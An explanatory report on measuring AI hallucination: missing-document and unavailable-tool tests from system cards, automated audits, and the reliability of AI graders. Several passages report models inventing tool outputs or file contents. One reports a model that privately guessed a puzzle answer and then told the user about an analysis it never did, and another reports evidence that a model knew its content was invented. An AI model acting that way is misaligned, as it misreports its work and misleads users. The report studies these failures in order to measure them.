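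### Why a missing document is the simplest absence probe

Any specific answer about the missing lease is a fabrication, because the context contains no lease. If the model gives a deposit of $250 and the tenant's lease happens to set that amount, the answer is a lucky guess. The model can still offer general advice, for example that many leases require a deposit, as long as it doesn't attribute this to the tenant's lease. If the missing file is a famous book such as *Alice*, the model could summarize it from memory, but it should add that nothing was attached.

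If a model describes a lease that was never supplied, it either answered without checking that there was a document or detected that the document was missing and answered anyway. The error can't be a misreading, because there were no distractors and no long text in which to lose track of a clause.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a model can accurately answer questions about long documents. A model that correctly reports a missing attachment may still confuse a security deposit with a pet deposit in a file of 400 passages.

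The test is easy to build because nobody has to search a document to confirm that something is absent. A tester can take questions from any existing benchmark and leave out the documents. The prompts are also short, so the test takes little compute to run. If each prompt has 100 tokens, 500 prompts come to 50,000 tokens, a quarter of the input for a single question at RIKER's longest context length.

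A complete test also needs prompts with the document attached, to catch models that always report it missing.

### Anthropic's two sets of 500 prompts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a test of "input hallucination" with two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file, run a system command or query a database, but the model has no tool to do so. In the second, part of the prompt is missing. The user may mention an attachment that isn't there or an earlier conversation that never happened, or a template may still have a placeholder where the text should be.

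Unfilled placeholders are a particular risk in automated systems. If a program fails to insert a contract into its prompt, an invented summary hides the fault, which the model would have exposed by asking for the contract.

An honest reply to the first set states that the tool is unavailable and may suggest a command for the user to run. An honest reply to the second set asks for what is missing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) counts a reply to the first set as a hallucination if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output. Anthropic gives no equally precise rule for the second set and does not specify whether people or a model graded the replies.

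The table gives the June card's scores, which are the percentage of prompts on which each model did not hallucinate.

| Model | Tool unavailable | Context missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the April card, gives the same figures for Mythos Preview, 84.8% and 93.8%, based on the card's chart. The chart's caption wrongly labels them as hallucination rates. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so it should score about the same, except where those safeguards pass a request to another model.

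Anthropic built the test from prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated. The scores therefore don't measure how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use, where most prompts are probably easier. The selection also makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it is. Suppose two equally good models each fabricate on a random 20% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts on which the first one failed. The second model will fabricate on about 20% of those and seem far better.

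According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on the tool prompts and Opus 4.6 scored 26.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairer baseline than Opus 4.6 because it had the best score of the earlier models, 61.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.1%, which suggests that closely related models fail on many of the same prompts.

### Why did Mythos 5 do worse?

Mythos 5 hallucinated on 18% of the prompts with missing context, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts, this 12-point gap is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the other three models on this set are small enough to be due to chance.

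Anthropic attributes the result to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer, which also raised its share of correct answers on knowledge questions. Instructions not to invent can produce the same kind of trade-off. But a general inclination to answer should also have hurt Mythos 5 on the tool prompts, where it did about as well as Mythos Preview.

Another result in the June card complicates the explanation. Anthropic tested whether models reject made-up concepts, asking about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and in a way that assumed it was real ("How is X usually applied?"). A model got credit only if it rejected the concept both times. Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview on this test of false premises about the world, even though it was worse at noticing missing material.

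A tester could use the same pairing for missing documents, asking "Is there a lease attached?" in one conversation and "What does the attached lease say about pets?" in another. A model that correctly answers "no" to the first question but invents a clause for the second can evidently detect that the lease is missing, so its error is in how it responds.

### From prompt sets to an automated audit

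Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, omits the two prompt sets from its honesty section. Mythos 5 had failed 18% of one set a month earlier, so the sets had not become too easy. The term "input hallucination" still appears as the name of one of several dozen measures in an automated audit, which Anthropic had also run on earlier models.

In the audit, an AI investigator holds about 3,200 sessions with the model, playing users and sometimes simulating tools. An AI judge scores each session on a scale up to 10. Input hallucination means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. This includes files that the model did receive, so the audit is closer to long-document question answering than the prompt sets were.

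The published score is an average over all sessions, including many in which the model has little opportunity to misreport a file. For example, if a model averaged 4 in the 5% of sessions that offered a real opportunity and scored zero in the rest, its overall average would be 0.2. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

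Opus 5's average was slightly higher than recent models' averages, but within the expected noise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports significantly less input hallucination than in previous models, based on about 4,100 sessions. Neither card's honesty section repeats the 500-prompt sets, so readers cannot tell whether the newer models notice a missing attachment more often than Mythos 5 did.

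The Opus 5 card also describes cases from training in which the model made up file contents or missing inputs, but gives no rate for them. In one case, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about the net, or flat pattern, of a cube. It wrote in its private reasoning, "without clearer net, I'll go with B". It then explained to the user how the diagonals on the faces lined up, although it had done no such analysis.

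Anthropic also examined transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. It used a method that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model represented its content as invented while writing it. If the method is reliable, improving how well the model reads would not prevent these fabrications, because the model already had the information it needed to avoid them. The analysis covered flagged transcripts from an early version of Opus 5, so it doesn't show how common this is.

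### OpenAI's test with deleted images

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar test with pictures. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It then measured how many replies were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. An answer about a deleted chart is deceptive because it implies that the model looked at the chart. The original questions, with their images, can serve as a control for models that wrongly claim an image is missing.

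The table compares OpenAI's o3 with its successor, GPT-5 in thinking mode. The first three rows give the share of deceptive replies. The last row is calculated from OpenAI's results on AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' collection of questions that a model should not answer directly.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Charts with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
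| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench: failed to abstain | 56% | 47% |

The missing-image rate fell by about 90%, while failures to abstain on AbstentionBench fell by only 16%. Training probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI had removed important content from some training requests, such as the image a user was asking about, and rewarded GPT-5 for saying that it could not complete the task. The missing-image test closely resembles those requests, whereas what is missing in AbstentionBench is often less obvious. The improvement is still useful to anyone who forgets an attachment.

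OpenAI continued to report on deception in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2 and has a separate section on hallucinations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI measured deceptive behavior on prompts chosen to represent ordinary use.

GPT-5's 9% comes from the test with deleted images, so it measures how the model behaves when an image is missing. It is not comparable with a rate from representative prompts, which indicates how often users encounter the problem, because few ordinary prompts have a missing image. If one prompt in 1,000 did, inventing the contents every time would add only 0.1 percentage points to a model's overall rate.

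### What system cards report about long documents

The honesty sections of the four Anthropic cards from 2026 have no test like the long-document test in the 2023 appendix, and the cards' factual tests are closed-book. The audit's input hallucination measure covers files, but Anthropic doesn't break it down by length. The Fable 5.1 card also lists very long interactions among the audit's possible blind spots.

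The long-context results are in the separate sections on capabilities. For Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, Anthropic used GraphWalks, which fills the context with a network of points and requires the model to trace the links between them. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the long-context section has only ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. A high score on either shows that a model can work with a lot of material, but neither measures how often the model reports a clause that isn't in a contract.

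OpenAI's main hallucination results for GPT-5 measure false claims about the world. A grading model with web access checked replies to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, and the share of false claims was 65% lower for GPT-5 thinking than for o3. A reply that correctly gives the usual rules on pet deposits could pass this check even if it attributed them to a lease that doesn't mention pets.

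Claude Opus 4.8 avoided hallucinating on 91% of Anthropic's prompts with missing context. On HALC-Bench, an independent test, it correctly answered "not mentioned" to 81% of the claims about company calls. The two tests use different questions and scoring rules, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of adding a long document.

A developer could measure that effect by asking the same questions under several conditions. For the question about pets, the model could receive no lease, another tenant's lease, the right lease without a pet clause, or the right lease with one. Repeating the last three conditions with short and long files would show whether the model starts fabricating when it has any document to misread or only when the document is long. The lease with the pet clause would also show whether the model wrongly denies that the clause exists.

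## Grading free-text answers against long documents

A computer can grade a yes-or-no answer to "Does the lease mention a pet deposit?" by comparing it with the correct one. A free-text answer to "What does the lease say about pets?" is harder to grade because it might contain ten claims, any of which could be made up. Each claim has to be checked against the whole lease, since the supporting sentence could be on any page. People do this slowly, so most testers use an AI judge, also called a grader. A hallucination detector, meaning any program that flags answers the text doesn't support, can do the same job.

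### How grading errors change the rate

A grader typically splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence for each one, and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In its source passage, the Battle of Gettysburg was fought on July 1–3, 1863, in and around the Pennsylvania town, and was the costliest battle and an often-cited turning point of the war. The model's answer repeats the dates, the place and the turning point, but adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. The passage gives no casualty figure, so one of the answer's four claims is unsupported. The table shows how one mistake at each step would change the result.

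| Grading | Claims | Unsupported | Share of claims | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | 25% | Hallucinated |
| Splitting drops the casualty figure | 3 | 0 | 0% | Sound |
| Search misses the sentence about the turning point | 4 | 2 | 50% | Hallucinated |
| Labeling accepts the figure because it is true | 4 | 0 | 0% | Sound |

The last column follows the usual rule that one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. Under this rule, a grader's small errors add up over a long answer. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently, it will flag 18% of fully supported ten-claim answers.

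The quality of splitting answers into claims varies widely. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. They found one factual error and 13 claims that made sense only with the surrounding text. *MedScore* (2025) tried a popular splitting method, FActScore, on three answers from a medical chatbot and judged 81.3% of the resulting claims invalid.

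Even when done well, splitting an answer into claims gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. *AtomCite* (2026), a system for checking citations, lost 1.2 to 1.8 points of accuracy when it split claims into finer facts. Grading whole sentences can hide an error in one claim, because a single label covers several claims. Sentences contained about five claims on average in two sets of summaries analyzed in *Averaging Bias* (2026). *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) concludes that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels, and otherwise makes no difference or does harm.

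### What a test of graders needs

To find out how often a grader is wrong, researchers need a collection of answers with trustworthy labels. Chen and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, list seven properties that such a benchmark should have:

- Models produced the hallucinations naturally, not because someone told them to.
- People verified the labels used for testing.
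- The contexts are long enough to make errors hard to spot.
- The training data include realistic labeling errors, since developers often have to train detectors on imperfect labels.
- Some hallucinations contradict the text and others add something it doesn't mention.
- The answers come from several models.
- The questions cover several subjects.

None of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed had all seven. Realistic labeling errors and long contexts were the most neglected. Only five benchmarks used the kind of documents that a retrieval system supplies. In the three they could use for testing, the average context ranged from 344 to about 3,100 characters. Their review omits *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a dataset for this purpose.

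Contexts in the TRIVIA+ benchmark average 9,300 characters (roughly 2,000 tokens), with a maximum of 94,000 (roughly 20,000 tokens). Even the longest is shorter than RIKER's shortest context, so TRIVIA+ provides little evidence about grading answers to questions about a novel or a large lease file.

To build it, Chen and colleagues took questions and passages from five existing datasets, including Wikipedia questions and medical documents. They asked a large commercial model, which they don't name for legal reasons, to answer the questions, and kept the questions where its answer shared very little wording with the reference answer. This raised the share of hallucinations without anyone having to write them. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

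Annotators from a pool of 18 labeled the answers sentence by sentence. In the first round, two people labeled each answer, and if they disagreed, up to four more labeled it. The researchers then dropped the least accurate annotators and had three people label each remaining answer. The final set has 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35%) contain a hallucination. The researchers had selected for suspicious answers, so this is not a natural rate.

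Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Agreement among three annotators was only 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So some of the detectors' remaining "errors" are probably mistakes in the labels.

### How the detectors scored

The table gives F1 scores for four of the six detectors. The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to use only the supplied article. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with three others to the same question and treats disagreement as a sign of hallucination. The last detector is a small Mistral model that the researchers trained on labeled examples.

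| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, under 1,000 characters | TRIVIA+, over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 82.5 | 61.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| Claude judge with three examples | 82.8 | 62.8 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 59.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 86.9 | 34.6 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 99.6 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 72.5 | 50.4 |

HaluEval's hallucinations come from a model instructed to write wrong answers. A trained detector identified almost all of them but did far worse on hallucinations that occurred naturally, so a high score on deliberate errors is weak evidence that a grader will work in practice.

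On TRIVIA+, the plain judge did as well as the more elaborate methods. It caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 29% of the answers without hallucinations. Its verdicts would put the hallucination rate at 47%, compared with 35% under the human labels.

Chen and colleagues conclude that all detectors degrade sharply on long contexts. The plain judge's F1 may have fallen because hallucinations were rarer in the long-context answers, at 28% compared with 40% for short contexts. Even if its false positive and false negative rates were the same at every length, that difference would lower its F1 by about 9 points, which is the drop in the table. The other detectors lost 12 to 23 points, so length probably did hurt them.

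The scores also mostly reflect how well the judge catches misreadings, because Chen and colleagues tested it on few inventions. Their test set had 197 answers that contradicted the text and only 27 whose worst fault was a claim the text didn't mention. The judge caught 83% of the contradictions and 74% of the unmentioned claims, but the second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

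Labels from a model can make another model look much better than it is. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels with the plain judge's verdicts, the F1 of the judge with three examples rose from 69.2 to 92.9. The two judges share a model and most of their prompt, so they make many of the same mistakes. This is a reason for caution about *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets using labels from GPT-4o mini. In that comparison, the best detector depends on the task and on the model that wrote the answers.

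### Absent from the reference or contradicted by it

Many tests give the grader a short reference answer instead of the document. Suppose the reference is "$250" and a model replies that the pet deposit is $250, refundable within 30 days. The refund period isn't in the reference but doesn't contradict it. Whether the grader counts such additions as hallucinations can greatly change the measured hallucination rate.

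Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested this on 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator marked 401 answers (45%) as hallucinated, counting only those that contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers, and the two annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

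Seven model judges then graded the same answers. Under a strict prompt, the judge had to count anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination, while under a correctness prompt it had to distinguish claims missing from the reference from claims that contradicted it. The table gives the sums of the published error counts for four of the judges.

| Judge | Hallucination rate, strict prompt | Sound answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucination rate, correctness prompt | Sound answers flagged (of 499) |
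|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 381 | 48% | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 255 | 44% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 84 | 44% | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 216 | 19% | 26 |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, changing the prompt nearly halved the measured hallucination rate for the same 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the strict prompt more leniently, so a more capable judge is not necessarily stricter or more lenient. With the correctness prompt, Llama was too lenient and missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers.

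Extra detail seems to be the cause. When the researchers removed elaborations from a set of answers graded with the strict prompt, the share of sound answers that were flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

The strict rule can still be right for questions about a document, despite these results. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness to the source is often the right target for such questions. Chen and colleagues' guidelines apply the rule even to specific facts that are true but missing from the article. But the rule is fair only if the grader has the whole document. A grader given only "$250" would flag the refund period even if the lease stated it.

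### Short texts, long texts and truncated texts

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compares seven detectors on 6,500 examples from existing datasets. The researchers work for Quotient AI, which sells the detector with the highest overall accuracy, 82%. The ranking changes with the length of the text. The table shows accuracy on one set of short statements and two sets of summaries.

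| Detector | How it checks an answer | Short statements (SNLI-hard) | Medical paper summaries | Government report summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patronus Lynx 8B | As a whole | 69% | 91% | 94% |
| Quotient Detections | Sentence by sentence | 86% | 63% | 60% |
| Bespoke MiniCheck 7B | Sentence by sentence | 92% | 58% | 51% |

The two sentence-based detectors caught nearly all the hallucinated summaries, but mainly because they flagged almost everything. Emery and colleagues suggest that a sentence taken alone loses its connection to the surrounding text, so a grader can't tell, for example, who "she" is. Counting an answer as hallucinated if any one sentence fails would also lead to over-flagging, because a summary has many more sentences than a short statement.

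The benchmark's construction also favors Lynx on summaries. Each hallucinated summary is paired with an unrelated document, a mismatch that is easy to notice from the whole text. Emery and colleagues also added ten irrelevant passages to the sound examples but not to the hallucinated ones, which could make a detector flag more sound answers. The documents behind the summaries average only 439 tokens, or about a page.

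*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He et al., 2026) uses longer documents, averaging about 17,500 tokens. It compares a detector that can read 32,000 tokens with one limited to 8,000, which truncated the text in 95% of the 337 examples.

| | Reads 32,000 tokens | Reads 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 55% | 6% |
| F1 | 50 | 10 |

The grader with half the document passed nearly every claim, rather than flagging the many true claims whose evidence it could not find. A test that used it would produce a misleadingly low hallucination rate.

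Even with the whole text, the long-context detector missed 45% of the hallucinations, and its scores imply that more than half of what it flagged was not hallucinated. Liu and colleagues had a model insert these hallucinations and labeled them automatically, so natural ones may be even harder to detect. In a separate test, the model the detector was built on reliably used evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond 4,000.

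Larger models do better on long texts, though their performance varies. *LongNovel* (2026) asked models to judge whether summaries of novels were accurate. Half of the summaries contained errors.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 68% | 67% |

These figures are uncertain by about 8 points either way, because there were only 100 summaries at each of the two longer lengths. Splitting the work into small pieces made little difference to GPT-5.2, but at 64,000 tokens it cut the accuracy of the older DeepSeek V3 from 68% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Some judges also flagged a sentence as wrong and then offered a "correction" identical to it.

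The newest judge models agree closely with people when grading single facts. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of long-document understanding, Qwen3.6-Plus had a kappa of 0.88 with human labels, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Correcting a measured rate

A tester who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a grader catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it flags 80 of those and 45 of the other 900. The measured hallucination rate is then 12.5%, although the true rate is 10%.

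To work backward, let *s* be the share of hallucinated answers the grader catches, *f* the share of sound answers it flags, *m* the measured rate and *t* the true rate. Then

*m* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978. To estimate *s* and *f*, the tester needs answers that both people and the grader have labeled. Uncertainty in those estimates adds to the uncertainty in the corrected rate. With 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers in the labeled set, the 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about 4% to 16%. About three-quarters of that variance comes from *f*, because most of the answers being tested are sound. Labeling more sound answers would therefore narrow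 the interval most, and the paper gives a way to use a small pilot to choose how many answers of each kind to label.

The correction matters most when hallucinations are rare. If the true rate were 1%, the same grader would report 5.75%. The best models in RIKER's June 2026 run had fabrication rates below 1%, and this grader could not measure rates that low without a very large labeled set.

A judge model can also misjudge many answers and still report a nearly correct hallucination rate, because its errors cancel out. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, about 21% of which were not supported by the document. The results imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 49% of the unsupported answers and wrongly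 flagged 17% of the supported ones, so it would report a rate of 23%. GPT-5 caught 68% of the unsupported answers but wrongly flagged 27% of the supported ones, so it would report 36%.

Comparing two models is riskier, because a grader's error rates may depend on which model wrote the answers. With Valjakka and colleagues' correctness prompt, GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 9% of the sound answers from Llama and 22% of those from Mistral. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 10%, and the example grader wrongly flags 5% of one model's sound answers but 10% of the other's. A tester who corrects both models' results using the 5% figure will estimate the second model's rate at 16%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using the same correction for two models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. It is safest to label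 some answers from each model.

### Model graders and answer keys

A fixed answer key, such as the one RIKER takes from its database, gives the same answers the same score every time. A model grader's verdicts can change with its version or its prompt, as GPT-5.4's did. Model graders also tend to favor their own writing, so FACTS Grounding averages the scores of two judges from different companies.

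An answer key works only when the tester can list the acceptable answers in advance, which is practical for a question about the monthly rent but not for "Summarize the tenant's duties". A test made up of short-answer questions may also miss fabrications that appear only when a model writes a long answer.

Models can grade free-text answers, but checking claims one by one penalizes only what an answer includes, so a vague answer can score well. Model graders also often miss omissions. Cheng and colleagues therefore have their graders disqualify replies that evade the request, such as a summary that says only that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell.

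A tester can combine the two methods. If the database records that a lease has no pet clause, the tester can ask the model to summarize the lease's rules on pets and have the grader decide only whether the reply says the lease requires a pet deposit. The grader then reads one paragraph instead of 400 passages, because the database already shows whether that claim is true. This would catch only the inventions the tester thought to look for, so someone would still need to check a sample of replies in full.
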